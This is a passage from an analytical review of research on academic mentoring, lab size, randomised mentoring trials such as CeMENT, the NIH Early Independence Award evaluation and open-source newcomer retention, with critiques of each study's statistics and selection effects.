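The low value for mathematics is partly an artefact, since mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically. At *Nature*, a scientist with one junior paper had a 10% chance of becoming a last author there, and a scientist with four had a nearly 20% chance. At *Physical Review D*, the chance was 25% regardless of how many junior papers the scientist had.

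Someone with four papers in *Nature* is probably an unusually good scientist with good contacts, so learning need not explain the increase. Sekara and colleagues had no data on rejected papers, and they acknowledge that good protégés tend to find good mentors. New senior authors' papers in *Nature* received about half as many citations as other papers, which counts against simple favouritism. Sekara and colleagues had expected these papers to be cited more, because outsiders would have to meet a higher standard. But famous names also attract citations, so quality may not explain the whole gap.

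If the effect does come from learning, newcomers who work without a mentor should be at the greatest disadvantage in biology and at the general journals, and at little or none in much of physics. But the chaperone in these data is the last author of the earlier paper, who may have been a collaborator rather than a mentor.

### Large and small groups

Successful mentors usually have many protégés. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects trainees. The study covered 1.5 million scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, according to Slashdot's *Study reveals lab size impacts PhD students academic careers*. From the 1980s to 1995, people trained in large groups were 38% to 48% less likely to survive in academia than those trained in small ones.

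The details of the method come from the smaller preprint version, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, which covers 309,654 scientists. It defines a person's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years before or after that person's graduation. The largest quarter of groups in each year count as large and the smallest quarter as small. A person counts as surviving if they train at least one student or postdoc within 25 years.

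Survivors from large groups collected more citations and trained more students than survivors from small groups, but a smaller share of people from large groups survived. Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave* gives the preprint's survival rates for physics in 1990 as 61% for small groups and 33% for large ones. Suppose that survivors from small groups receive 10 citations a year and survivors from large groups 14, and count those who left as zero. The average per person trained is then 6.1 for small groups and 4.6 for large ones. In this example, a student who compared only the survivors would choose the large group, even though the average trainee received more citations in the small one.

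The survivors' advantage may come entirely from selection rather than better training. If only the strongest third of a large group survive, they will look better than the strongest three-fifths of a small one. The preprint similarly criticizes earlier research, including Ma and colleagues' study, for concentrating on people who stayed in academia.

Their own data also have a weakness, because the mentoring records came from the Academic Family Tree, which depends on volunteers. A well-known laboratory may list everyone who ever worked there, while a student who left research after training with an obscure professor may never get an entry. This would make survival in small groups look better than it was. They also counted anyone who chose a research job in industry as a dropout, and large groups may well attract more people with such plans.

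The finding is also hard to reconcile with that of Liénard and colleagues, who used the same website and nearly the same definition of success. In their data, people were more likely to succeed if their postdoctoral mentor had more trainees. The results may differ because Liénard and colleagues included only people who had completed a postdoc. If large groups lose most of their members before that stage, those who remain could benefit from a busy and successful mentor.

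Competition for the mentor's time is the most obvious reason why a large group might harm its members. Slashdot reports that successful scientists from large groups had typically published more papers as first author with their mentor as last author, which suggests that they got more of the mentor's attention. Mentors may have given more attention to people who already looked likely to succeed. Ma and colleagues found that protégés whose mentors had more students were less likely to win prizes, after allowing for other traits.

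In economics, by contrast, Angrist and Diederichs found no harm from having a busy adviser. The average student had about three advisers, and economics students seldom depend on one professor's laboratory for equipment and money. Members of a large laboratory can also learn from each other. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), a study of bioscientists, cites earlier evidence that postdocs and senior students may do more for doctoral students' skills than faculty mentoring does. A student whose famous adviser is often away may therefore still get plenty of guidance, unlike a newcomer working alone.

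### Does independence cause success?

Ma and colleagues interpret the breaking-away result as a benefit of independence. They think mentors pass on skills that are hard to write down, such as choosing problems and framing questions, and that protégés benefit most when they apply these skills to new subjects. They also suggest that joint papers may make a protégé look dependent. In Kellogg Insight, Uzzi says protégés have a responsibility to branch out into new research.

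But able people also find it easier to become independent. A researcher with good ideas gets a job, wins grants and attracts collaborators, and soon has less reason to write with a former adviser. One who is struggling may stay on the adviser's projects because nothing else is available. Ma and colleagues matched mentors carefully, but they did not match independent protégés with dependent ones. They instead adjusted for recorded traits such as citations and number of coauthors.

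A simpler problem with the coauthored share is that a long and productive career lowers it automatically, because Ma and colleagues calculated it over a protégé's whole body of work. Suppose that two students each write five papers with their adviser, and then one publishes 95 more without the adviser and the other publishes 15 more. Their coauthored shares are 5% and 25%, although they were equally close to the adviser during training. A long career also gives a scientist more time to move into topics that the mentor never studied.

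Measures of closeness from early in a career avoid most of this problem, and they give a different picture:

| Study | Measure of closeness | Period | People who were closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Share of papers written with the mentor | Whole career | Won fewer prizes |
| Liénard and colleagues | Similarity to the postdoctoral mentor's research | Up to the end of the postdoc | Were more likely to stay in research |
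| Angrist and Diederichs | Thesis cites an adviser | Doctorate | Published more |
| Angrist and Diederichs | Published with an adviser | Up to graduation | Showed no clear difference |

The report that successful scientists from large groups had written more first-author papers with their mentors fits the same pattern. *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019), which examined papers from the first three years of a career, fits it too. Writing with a top scientist made no difference to junior researchers who were in the top tenth for productivity, citations and the prestige of their institution. Those in the top tenth on none of these measures were much more likely to become top scientists by their twentieth year if they had written with one. Top scientists may have noticed promise that didn't show in these measures, so this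 too could be selection.

These studies differ in the outcomes they measure as well as in timing. Staying in research is much easier than winning a prize, and working closely with a mentor might help with the first but hinder the second. Still, the simplest account that fits all the findings is that successful scientists tend to work closely with a mentor during training and separately afterwards. This account is consistent with both readings of the breaking-away result, but nobody has shown that an early separation is beneficial.

 

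Cases where the relationship ended for reasons other than ability would be more informative. Collaborators of elite life scientists published less after those scientists died. This gives no sign that a forced separation helps, though many of the collaborators were already established.

A protégé with few joint papers could also have had more guidance than one with many, so it would be a mistake to treat a low count as a sign of little supervision. Garmire (2021), in *Mentorship is not co-authorship*, criticised another study for a similar mistake, counting papers with senior colleagues as informal mentoring. An economics adviser may read every draft of a thesis without becoming an author, while the head of a large laboratory may be named as an author after a single meeting.

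The independent scientists in these studies had all trained under someone. Even the computer scientists classed as highly independent in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* wrote about half of their doctoral papers with their advisers. Their success supports letting trained researchers choose their own questions, but it does little to support leaving newcomers without a mentor.

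## A randomised trial of mentoring for assistant professors

Studies of advisers struggle to separate a mentor's effect from the way mentors and students choose each other. CeMENT, a short mentoring workshop for women who were assistant professors of economics, avoided this problem by choosing participants at random. A committee of the American Economic Association that monitors the position of women in the profession began running it in 2004. Assistant professors usually have several years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and earlier research had put women's chances of getting it 14 to 21 percentage points below men's. Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010) reported the first results in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* and knew of no other randomised trial of a mentoring programme in academia.

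### The lottery and the workshop

More than 80 women applied for each workshop. The organisers removed incomplete and unsuitable applications, sorted the rest by research field and drew lots within each field. They would admit five of the eight applicants in a field, for example, and keep the other three as a control group. The draw took no account of talent or ambition, so the two groups could differ only by chance.

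The workshop lasted two days. Participants sat in groups of four or five from the same field, with one or two senior economists as mentors. Everyone had circulated a paper or grant proposal beforehand, and the group spent about an hour on each. Between these discussions, panels of mentors talked about publishing, grants, teaching, tenure and work-life balance. The programme required nothing afterwards, although many participants said they stayed in touch with one another. The workshop therefore took at most about one day of a senior economist's time per participant.

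On average, the applicants had finished their doctorates three years earlier and had published almost three articles. Three quarters worked at institutions that awarded doctorates. Most already had a mentor (66% of the participants and 57% of the control group). The trial therefore measures the effect of a little extra mentoring on people who could already do research.

### The first five years

Blau and colleagues had data on 126 participants and 91 controls from the workshops of 2004, 2006 and 2008. They followed the first group for five years, the second for three and the third for one. After one year they found little effect, as they had expected given how slowly economics journals publish. The later differences were larger but are harder to interpret because of the 2006 lottery. Every applicant from a top-ten department that year happened to draw a place in the workshop, and the participants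 had more publications than the controls before it began.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They adjusted for whether a woman already had a post in a top-ten department and for her earlier articles in four leading journals. They also measured how much each woman's record had changed since she applied. The table gives the participants' advantage over the controls under each method.

| Outcome | Workshop | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Change since applying |
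|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any article in a leading journal, after 3 years | 2004 | +17 points | +11 points | +14 points |
| | 2006 | +22 points | +6 points | +3 points |
| Any article in a leading journal, after 5 years | 2004 | +25 points | +20 points | +23 points |
| Total publications, after 3 years | 2004 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| | 2006 | +1.6 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Total publications, after 5 years | 2004 | +3.0 | +2.7 | +2.4 |

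The last column is the most trustworthy for the 2006 group, because the adjustment in the column before it leaves out most of the participants' earlier publications. By that measure, the 2006 workshop had no effect on total publications after three years. The encouraging interim results therefore come mainly from the 79 women in the 2004 group, which is too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence intervals for the five-year change are about 5 to 40 percentage points for leading journals and about 0.3 to 4.5 for total publications.

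The evidence on grants was weaker. After five years, participants from 2004 had won on average 0.4 more federal research grants than the controls, but the difference fell to 0.3 after adjustment and was no longer statistically significant.

### Tenure and longer careers

The same four economists published a longer follow-up in 2020, restricted to women who had had enough time to come up for tenure. According to Ginther and Na (2021), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, it found that participants were more likely to stay in academia and to win tenure in a top-50 economics department. By chance, the 2006 draw put more women who already worked in leading departments in the participant group, so a fair comparison of top-50 tenure has to allow for where each woman started.

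Ginther and Na studied 512 women who had applied between 2004 and 2016, and counted what they published before tenure. Eighty-three of the unsuccessful applicants reapplied, and 60 of them eventually attended. Women who reapplied may be unusually ambitious, so comparing women who attended with women who never did would bring back a selection effect.

Ginther and Na instead grouped women by the result of their first application and scaled up the difference in outcomes to allow for later attendance. As an invented example, suppose 95% of first-time winners and 20% of first-time losers eventually attended, and the winners published 1.2 more papers on average. Winning raised attendance by 75 percentage points, so the estimated effect of attending is 1.2 / 0.75 = 1.6 papers.

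The real estimate was also 1.6 papers, a 26% increase on the average. Participants published 0.21 more articles in the five leading journals, a 78% increase, and their work received 43 more citations. These are large effects for two days of mentoring.

The winners and losers were less well matched in this larger sample. First-time winners had finished their doctorates about a year before the losers, and fewer of them had started at low-ranked institutions. Ginther and Na attribute this to a rule change after 2014 that gave previous applicants another chance to take part. They adjusted for years since the doctorate, and the estimates were similar or slightly larger among the women in the 2020 follow-up, most of whom must have applied before the change. The rule change is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

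Publications and tenure did not improve in the same places. Among women whose first job was at one of the 200 highest-ranked institutions, participants published 1.3 more papers, with no clear gain in leading journals or citations. Among the other women, participants published 1.6 more papers and received 61 more citations. Yet the women at lower-ranked institutions had less success in getting tenure. Ginther and Na call this "a troubling puzzle" and suggest that bias may play a part. Some of the contrast may also be noise, since each half of the sample is small.

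### How two days could have such an effect

CeMENT's organisers hoped to widen women's professional networks, and participants gained about three more coauthors before tenure than the controls. But they rarely met these coauthors at the workshop. Ginther and Na found only 20 papers that participants had written with someone from their own workshop, out of 3,161 publications by all the women in the study.

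When Ginther and Na compared women with the same number of coauthors, the gain in publications fell from 1.6 papers to about 0.6. Wider networks may have produced most of the benefit, but publishing more also adds coauthors. A woman who writes two extra papers, each with a different pair of colleagues, gains four coauthors even if the workshop only taught her to finish papers faster. Either explanation fits the drop from 1.6 to 0.6. Adjusting for coauthors made no difference to the gain in leading journals, so coauthors don't seem to account for that part.

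Ginther and Na conclude that the information and advice at the workshop helped. That is plausible, since an hour of comments on one draft could hardly produce more than one extra paper directly. But the lottery winners received the advice, the comments and the contact with peers together, so the trial can't show which mattered most.

This limits what a funder can infer about newcomers. Advice on where to submit papers and how tenure committees think helps people who already have papers to submit. People starting a first project may need help choosing a question and noticing mistakes, probably over months. They might gain much more from regular mentoring than the economists gained in the trial, and much less from a two-day workshop.

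### Other trials that counted papers or grants

If two days of mentoring can add 1.6 papers, a longer programme might add more. Rubio, White and colleagues (2025), in *Building Up a Biomedical Research Workforce Trial*, tested a ten-month programme for 224 postdocs and early-career faculty members from groups underrepresented in biomedical research, including women. They randomised 25 American medical centres rather than individuals. At the centres assigned to the programme, participants met a mentor monthly and took courses in grant writing and scientific writing. *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic*, an earlier paper on the trial, describes the mentors as mid-career faculty members slightly senior to the participants. At the other centres, participants relied on whatever mentoring they could find locally.

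Over three years, the two groups did not differ significantly in publications or in applications for federal health research grants. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which closed laboratories and reduced output in both groups, making any difference harder to detect. The kind of mentoring may also matter. This programme's mentors came from the participant's institution and discussed the unwritten rules of academic life, whereas CeMENT's mentors came from the participant's field and read her work. No trial has compared the two approaches directly.

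The trial in *Grant writing coaching groups* offers some evidence that expertise in the field matters. Every participant had a coach and a scientific mentor who knew their subject. In half of the groups, the mentor also had to review an early draft in writing, attend at least one coaching session and meet the coach once. This modest involvement raised the odds of a grant for faculty members, with an odds ratio of 1.87, although the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.07 to 3.27). *Grant writing coaching groups* found no clear overall benefit from 18 months of access to extra individual coaching.

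The same trial found no benefit of structured involvement for the 96 postdocs, the most junior people in it. About 22% of them won a grant, with almost no difference between the groups. The researchers suggest that postdocs already had close contact with their mentors, so there was less to add. But their adjusted odds ratio was 0.65, with an interval from 0.21 to 2.02, so the data fit either a substantial harm or a doubling of the odds.

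A trial can also contain comparisons that are not random. *The Role of Mock Reviewing Sessions in the National Research Mentoring Network* (Mubasher, Pearson and colleagues, 2023) reports on 210 early-career investigators, some of whom were assigned a wider network of advisers by lottery. The paper's title describes it as a randomised controlled study, but its main result concerns practice reviews of grant applications, which the lottery did not assign. Researchers submitted 68% of the applications that had gone through a practice review and 38% of the others. But applicants needed a complete draft to get a review, and people with a complete draft are more likely to submit it anyway. The reviewed applications were no more likely to win funding. By the time of the report, 19% of them had, compared with 24% of the rest.

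### Trials that measured confidence and skill

Participants usually like being mentored, and their confidence often improves. The women who attended CeMENT rated it 6.63 out of 7 for helpfulness. In the trial by Rubio and colleagues, mentored participants scored higher than the others on self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability), resilience and optimism, but they did not publish more. The differences were small. Self-efficacy, for instance, was 1.2 points higher on a scale from 6 to 36.

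Confidence may keep people in research, so a funder could reasonably care about it. But this trial shows that measuring confidence is a poor substitute for measuring output. So does the political science workshop, where the only detectable improvement was in participants' sense of belonging. That workshop's two-year follow-up may have been too short, since CeMENT's effects were small after one year and larger after three and five.

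Other researchers have tried to improve the mentors. Pfund and colleagues (2014), in *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*, randomly assigned 283 mentors at 16 institutions to eight hours of training or none. The training used case studies on topics such as setting expectations and encouraging a protégé's independence. About three months later, trained mentors' ratings of their own skill had risen by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.18 for untrained mentors.

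Mentors who have just spent eight hours on a course may expect to have improved, so their protégés' opinions are more informative than their own. Almost none of the protégés knew whether their mentor had taken the course. Their ratings before and after it showed no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers asked them to look back and rate the mentor's earlier skill again, the groups did differ, with the protégés of trained mentors reporting an improvement of 0.35 points and the others 0.16.

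*Randomized controlled trial of a group peer mentoring model* found a similar gap in a trial of 40 medical researchers in early mid-career. Participants' vitality scores did not rise significantly more than the control group's, but they perceived a much larger change in themselves, by about 1.5 standard deviations. People may judge their improvement more accurately in retrospect, or they may exaggerate it. Either way, a programme that only asks its graduates how much they gained will probably get favourable results.

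Pfund and colleagues did not follow the protégés long enough to compare their grants or publications. We therefore still do not know whether eight hours of training for a mentor improves the protégé's research.

### Why nobody was left without a mentor

The participants in these trials were mostly faculty members and postdocs, and the control groups kept whatever guidance they already had. None of the trials assigned beginners to have either a mentor or no mentor. Because the trials tested additions to normal academic supervision, even a clear null result would not show that newcomers can manage without supervision.

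Ethics is one obstacle. *Grant writing coaching groups* had no uncoached control group because the researchers considered it wrong to withhold coaching when they thought the evidence already favoured it. But they also turned away 158 eligible applicants for lack of space. If they had chosen among the eligible applicants by lottery and followed the rejected ones, much as CeMENT's organisers did, they would have had a control group without reducing the number of people coached. Any mentoring programme with more suitable applicants than places could do the same, including one for people starting their first research project.

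## Scientists funded to skip the postdoc

The mentoring trials gave researchers extra guidance, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs an award that does roughly the opposite. Since 2011, its Early Independence Award has paid a few recent doctoral graduates each year to skip the postdoc and start their own research groups. People who have just finished clinical training can also apply. The early awards offered $250,000 a year for up to five years, excluding the host institution's overheads.

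### The case for skipping

*Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the reasoning behind the award, partly from public documents. Biomedical postdocs last about five years on average, and young scientists increasingly choose careers outside academia. An exceptional student may already know how to shape a research programme, win grants and manage staff. More years of supervision would add little for that student, and might stifle new ideas or drive the student out of research. This reasoning depends on NIH being able to recognise such students at about the time they graduate.

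It seems to conflict with Liénard and colleagues' finding that the postdoctoral mentor's traits predict a scientist's success better than the graduate mentor's. But they studied scientists in general, and the award is for a small minority who supposedly need less training than the rest.

### What the host provides

Applicants need a host institution that will give them an independent post, which can be temporary. In its current call for applications, NIH (2026) requires the host to describe the laboratory space, staff and financial support it offers, and to explain how it will protect 80% of the awardee's time for independent research. NIH staff visit near the end of the first year and can cut or stop the funding if the host's support is inadequate.

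The host must also name mentors, state how often they will meet the awardee and show that the mentors have experience or training in mentoring. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks for mentoring equivalent to what assistant professors get. Awardees control their own research questions but have senior colleagues to consult. Whether awardees are unsupervised depends on whether those colleagues regularly review the research or only advise on matters such as hiring.

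The first awardees may have had less help. Tinkle and colleagues describe the 2011 call as emphasising a supportive advisory environment rather than a mentoring one. One awardee told them that the award overlooked "the critical need for mentorship at ALL stages of an academic career", and that it took several years to get enough mentorship. This person had wanted help setting up a group and balancing duties, but had not needed help choosing research questions.

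### Building a comparison group

Tinkle and colleagues worked at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which NIH commissioned to evaluate the award. They studied all 39 people who received it in fiscal years 2011 to 2013, because only those groups had completed five years.

They first looked for young scientists with similar awards from private foundations. They found 17, but 14 had also won the Early Independence Award, which left three. The overlap suggests that several funders were choosing the same few outstanding graduates.

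The researchers turned instead to the R01, NIH's standard research grant, which is similar in size and length. They narrowed the field in steps:

| Step | Grants remaining |
|---|---|
| New R01 grants, fiscal years 2011 to 2013 | 10,588 |
| Total direct costs within the awardees' range ($962,144 to $1,367,632) | 4,477 |
| Duration within the awardees' range (3.9 to 7.0 years) | 4,022 |
| Held by early-stage investigators | 1,108 |
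| Closest matches, three for each awardee | 117 |

An early-stage investigator is someone who finished training within the past ten years and has not yet held a major NIH grant. For the last step, the researchers used each grant's cost and duration to estimate how likely it was to be an Early Independence Award, then picked the R01s whose estimates were closest to the awardees'. They wanted three R01s per awardee because they expected only a quarter of the R01 holders to answer a survey.

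This procedure matches grants, so the two groups had about the same money for about the same time. A later check found that the groups were also spread similarly across broad areas of science. But the procedure did not match the researchers on earlier publications, university or reviewers' opinions, so the awardees could have been much more talented than the comparison group, or less talented.

Among those who answered the survey, the R01 holders had a median of eight years of research experience after their training, compared with less than one year for the awardees.

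### The results

Tinkle and colleagues counted papers that acknowledged each grant and appeared within six years of its start. The last row of the table comes from the survey. The row on years to a later grant covers only the people who won one, about half of each group. The other rows cover all 39 awardees and the 117 R01 holders, though some of these rows leave out one R01 holder who had no papers in that time.

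| Measure | Awardees | R01 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per grant | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| Papers per grant per year | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Citations per paper | 59.3 | 35.9 |
| Citations per paper per year | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| Relative citation ratio | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Won a later NIH research or career grant | 51% | 53% |
| Years to first such grant | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Hired into a tenured post | 40% | 28% |

The relative citation ratio compares a paper's citations per year with those of the median NIH-funded paper in its field, which scores 1.

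The evaluation reports that the awardees published significantly more papers per grant, but the significance depends on an unsuitable test. The test assumes that paper counts vary between grants only as much as purely random counts would (a Poisson distribution). For 39 grants averaging 15.7 papers, that implies a standard error of about 0.6, whereas the evaluation's table gives 2.1. Based on the tabulated errors for both groups, the standard error of the 2.7-paper gap is about 2.3, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The difference in papers per year was not significant either.

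The lead in citations is more convincing, though smaller than it first looks. The count includes every paper that acknowledged the grant, even if the grant holder was not an author. One of the awardees' papers, a reference catalogue of human genetic variation, had 2,766 citations and alone raised their average by about four. At NIH's request, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the papers on which the grant holder was first or last author. The awardees' lead fell from 65% to 30% in citations per paper and from 76% to 52% in the relative citation ratio. More than half of the citations to the awardees' papers were to work they had not led.

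The 52% lead after adjusting for field is still considerable, but a few very successful people could account for much of it. These 382 papers came from only 39 awards, and the tests treat each paper as a separate piece of evidence. One project did account for much of the gap in a score for attention in the news and on social media, where the awardees averaged 104.5 and the R01 holders 23.0. Seven of the ten highest-scoring papers came from one awardee's project on doctors and health care spending. Without that project, the awardees averaged 52.1, still more than twice the R01 holders' average.

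The evaluation's figures for cost per citation, $5,660 for awardees and $21,223 for R01 holders, exaggerate the difference in value for money. The researchers calculated cost per citation for each grant and averaged the results, so a grant with hardly any citations can greatly raise the average. Dividing the awardees' total spending by their total citations gives about $1,300.

The two groups took about the same time to publish a first paper. But when Tinkle and colleagues counted only papers that the grant holder had led, the R01 holders seemed to publish sooner. At any given time, R01 holders who had not yet published such a paper were 1.43 times as likely to do so as awardees who had not (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.09). The difference just misses statistical significance, but it fits the idea that people straight out of a doctorate need longer to get a laboratory working.

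### Managing a laboratory

Twenty-five of the 39 awardees and 39 of the 117 R01 holders completed the survey. The clearest difference in readiness was in managing technical staff, which 48% of the awardees said they had been prepared to do when they applied, compared with 77% of the R01 holders. The awardees were also less likely to say they had understood the complexities of setting up a laboratory (64% against 79%), but in such a small survey that difference could be due to chance.

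Overall, the awardees did not report a harder transition than the R01 holders. About 40% of each group reported unforeseen problems, and 72% of awardees said they had become independent without significant difficulty, compared with 56% of R01 holders. Respondents were recalling events six or more years earlier, and some evidently misread the questions. Eleven of the 25 awardees said they already had an independent research post when they applied, although the award was for people in mentored positions.

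More of the awardees than of the R01 holders had accepted a tenure-track offer from another institution (64% against 13%), and fewer had been promoted where they held the grant (56% against 90%). This makes sense if many of the awardees started in temporary posts. The R01 holders were more senior academically by the time of the survey, as one would expect given that they had started years earlier.

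Several awardees complained that the award unintentionally ended their new investigator status almost as soon as they graduated, because it counts as a first major NIH grant. One had trouble gathering enough preliminary data for an R01 before the money ran out. The R01 holders had also lost that status, but only after several more years to build up a research programme.

With so few replies, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.73 standard deviations or more, so similar answers on tenure or work-life balance are weak evidence that the groups really were similar.

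### Two groups of winners

Tinkle and colleagues conclude that NIH found people who could become independent early and do productive, influential research, and their data support that. The comparison can't show that the postdoc is unnecessary, because both groups had passed a demanding selection.

The awardees were chosen for their promise. Universities nominated their preferred candidates, and NIH's reviewers picked the best of these. In recent years only 20% of applications have succeeded. The awardees might also have written highly cited papers, perhaps better ones, if they had done a postdoc. Tinkle and colleagues acknowledge that some may have had unusually good doctoral training, or advisers who were skilled at promoting them.

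The R01 holders had also been through a selection, which biases the comparison against the awardees. Suppose 100 new doctorates take postdocs and 15 of them eventually win an R01. The evaluation would compare the awardees with those 15 and ignore the other 85. If the awardees had taken postdocs, some of them would probably never have won a major grant. Matching the R01 holders is therefore a stronger result than matching the average postdoc would be.

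The awardees achieved in roughly the first six years after their training what the R01 holders achieved about eight years later with the same amount of money. Even equal output would then be a point in favour of the award. But funders also benefit from the research people do as postdocs, and the evaluation leaves out everything the R01 holders published before their grant.

The R01 holders did not all follow the standard route either. About 31% reported two years or less as a postdoc, and 18% reported none. Tinkle and colleagues found from their career histories that all of them had at least three years of research experience, some of it in junior faculty or industry jobs. They treat this as equivalent to a postdoc. The experience may be equivalent, but an instructor or company scientist may have had much more or much less supervision than a postdoc. The evaluation therefore compares researchers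 who had little experience with researchers who had a lot, and how much supervision they had in those years is unknown.

Finally, the awardees were well supported. All 25 who replied said their colleagues supported their early independence, and 92% said their institution valued their research, compared with about 61% of the R01 holders. A university can now submit only two applications a year, so it has good reason to look after a candidate who wins. Someone working alone on an individual grant, as many alignment researchers have done, has no department with an interest in their success.

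### Comparing winners with rejected applicants

Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, since they sought the same opportunity at the same career stage. Such a comparison could be made for Germany's Emmy Noether Programme. According to the University of Konstanz's *Emmy Noether Programme*, it lets postdocs and junior professors on fixed-term contracts lead their own group for six years.

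Neufeld (2016), in *Determining effects of individual research grants on publication output and impact*, analysed the publications of 280 people in medicine and biology who applied to the programme between 2000 and 2006. Productive applicants tend to stay productive, and they are also more likely to win. Neufeld's model separates these two effects of past performance, so that the winners' head start does not count as an effect of the funding. For example, suppose the winners publish four more papers than the rejected applicants after the decision, but their earlier records predict a gap of three. The estimated effect of the programme would then be one paper.

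This comparison is fairer than the one between Early Independence awardees and R01 holders, but it can't remove every difference between the groups. Reviewers read the proposals as well as the publication lists, so if someone with few papers won with a brilliant proposal and later did well, that success would look like an effect of the grant. The programme also takes people who have already done some postdoctoral research, so the comparison can help show what leading a group adds for a trained postdoc, but not whether someone with a new doctorate could have skipped the training.

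Studies of this type differ on whether early grants raise output. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared funded and rejected medical researchers in Russia and found no effect on their articles, citations or higher doctorates, with or without adjusting for their earlier articles. It also reviewed comparisons from elsewhere, whose results varied widely. The largest gain was about six extra articles, in a study of physicists by Böhmer and colleagues.

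NIH could make the same comparison for its own award. It makes about ten awards a year with a 20% success rate, so it turns down roughly 40 applicants a year. Most of them presumably go on to an ordinary postdoc, so comparing the awardees with the best of the rejected applicants would come much closer to showing the effect of skipping the postdoc.

### Money and independence

Even if awardees did better than rejected applicants who became postdocs, the money might be the reason, because the award provides a large grant as well as independence. Evidence on grants that don't change a researcher's independence can help show how likely that is.

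*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied everyone who applied for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000. These fellowships support people who work under a mentor. NIH ranks applications by reviewers' scores, so the study could compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, who should have been almost equally good. This method, called regression discontinuity, works best with a strict cutoff, but NIH staff can depart from the ranking. Winning a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase, which implies that unsuccessful applicants averaged about five.

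Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that a standard NIH research grant also added about one paper in five years, an increase of only 7% for these more established applicants. This may be partly because researchers who are turned down for one grant find another. If so, the estimates measure the value of winning a particular grant, and having no funding at all could reduce output far more.

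Both results suggest that extra money has a modest effect on researchers whose independence doesn't change. If Early Independence awardees greatly outperformed similar people who took postdocs, money alone would probably not explain the difference. This inference is uncertain, though, because a new PhD graduate may gain more from receiving over a million dollars than an established scientist whose laboratory is already running.

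Counting papers would also be a poor way to measure the effect of independence, because people who run a group put their names on papers that their students and postdocs write. An awardee could easily publish twice as much as an equally good postdoc just by employing people. Measuring citations per paper, or judging only each person's best few papers, avoids part of this problem.

Funders can also help people become independent by paying for their supervised training. NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018) summarises a study by Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, which found that the programme that includes NIH's postdoctoral fellowships increased the number of postdocs who later won an NIH grant. Early independence is worth choosing only if it is better than a well-funded postdoc, and no study has yet compared the two directly.

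### The award in 2026

The award still exists, but NIH announced on its *Funding Opportunity* page that it would not run the fiscal year 2026 round because of administrative changes and delays in approvals. Existing awardees kept their funding.

NIH opened the next round in June 2026 and closed it on 10 September. It raised the maximum to $350,000 a year for up to five years and expects to make about ten awards from a budget of $5.7 million. Reviewers will assess the applications in March 2027, and the winners must start by the end of September. NIH has forecast another round of about the same size, with applications due in September 2027.

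Tinkle and colleagues recommended another evaluation ten to twelve years after the awards end, to see whether the early gains last. The first ten recipients' awards were due to end in 2016, so their evaluation would fall between 2026 and 2028. NIH still lists only the 2020 evaluation on its website.

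## Open-source newcomers with and without mentors

NIH gives early independence to about ten carefully chosen scientists a year, whereas open-source software projects let anyone read the code, propose a change and go on contributing for years without applying to join. Thousands of newcomers therefore start without a mentor. Each project's public history records the author and date of every accepted change, so researchers can count even the people who soon give up. Most newcomers become inactive after their initial contributions, according to *Do Good, Stay Longer?* (2026).

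Contributing to open-source software is easier to learn alone than research. A newcomer can pick a task from a public list of known bugs, while a researcher has to find a question worth asking. Automatic tests often show within minutes whether a fix works. An experienced developer normally reviews each change before the project accepts it, so even a newcomer without a mentor gets some expert feedback. Someone doing research alone may work for months before a referee reads anything. A mentor therefore probably matters less in open source than in research. A few research groups, such as EleutherAI, do let volunteers join in a similar way. Most studies of open source measure how much people contribute and how long they stay, which reveals little about how good their work is.

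### Events with and without mentors

*Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) compared 2,001 newcomers who joined open-source projects through organised events with 2,001 who joined on their own (solo newcomers). Both groups worked in the same 330 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Only 909 of the event participants had mentors. Of these, 739 came through Google Summer of Code and 170 through a similar programme run by the Linux Foundation. Both programmes pair newcomers with experienced developers for about three months. The other 1,092 came through Hacktoberfest and 24 Pull Requests, which last a month or two, encourage contributions with game-like incentives and assign no mentors.

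Ouf and Guizani call someone a core contributor if that person ever belonged to the smallest group responsible for 80% of a project's commits (recorded sets of changes to the code). They count someone as having left after more than five months without activity.

| How newcomers joined | Number | Became core contributors | Median months before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event with mentors | 909 | 14.0% | 5.9 |
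| Event without mentors | 1,092 | 10.6% | 9.8 (only those who continued after the event) |
| All events | 2,001 | 12.1% | 8.2 |
| On their own | 2,001 | 9.6% | 4.8 |

Ouf and Guizani give a p-value below 0.001 for the gap between 12.1% and 9.6%. A standard chi-squared test on those percentages gives about 0.01, which is still fair evidence of a difference. But most of the difference comes from the events with mentors, whose participants became core contributors 4.4 percentage points more often than solo newcomers. For events without mentors, the gap was only one point, which chance could easily produce.

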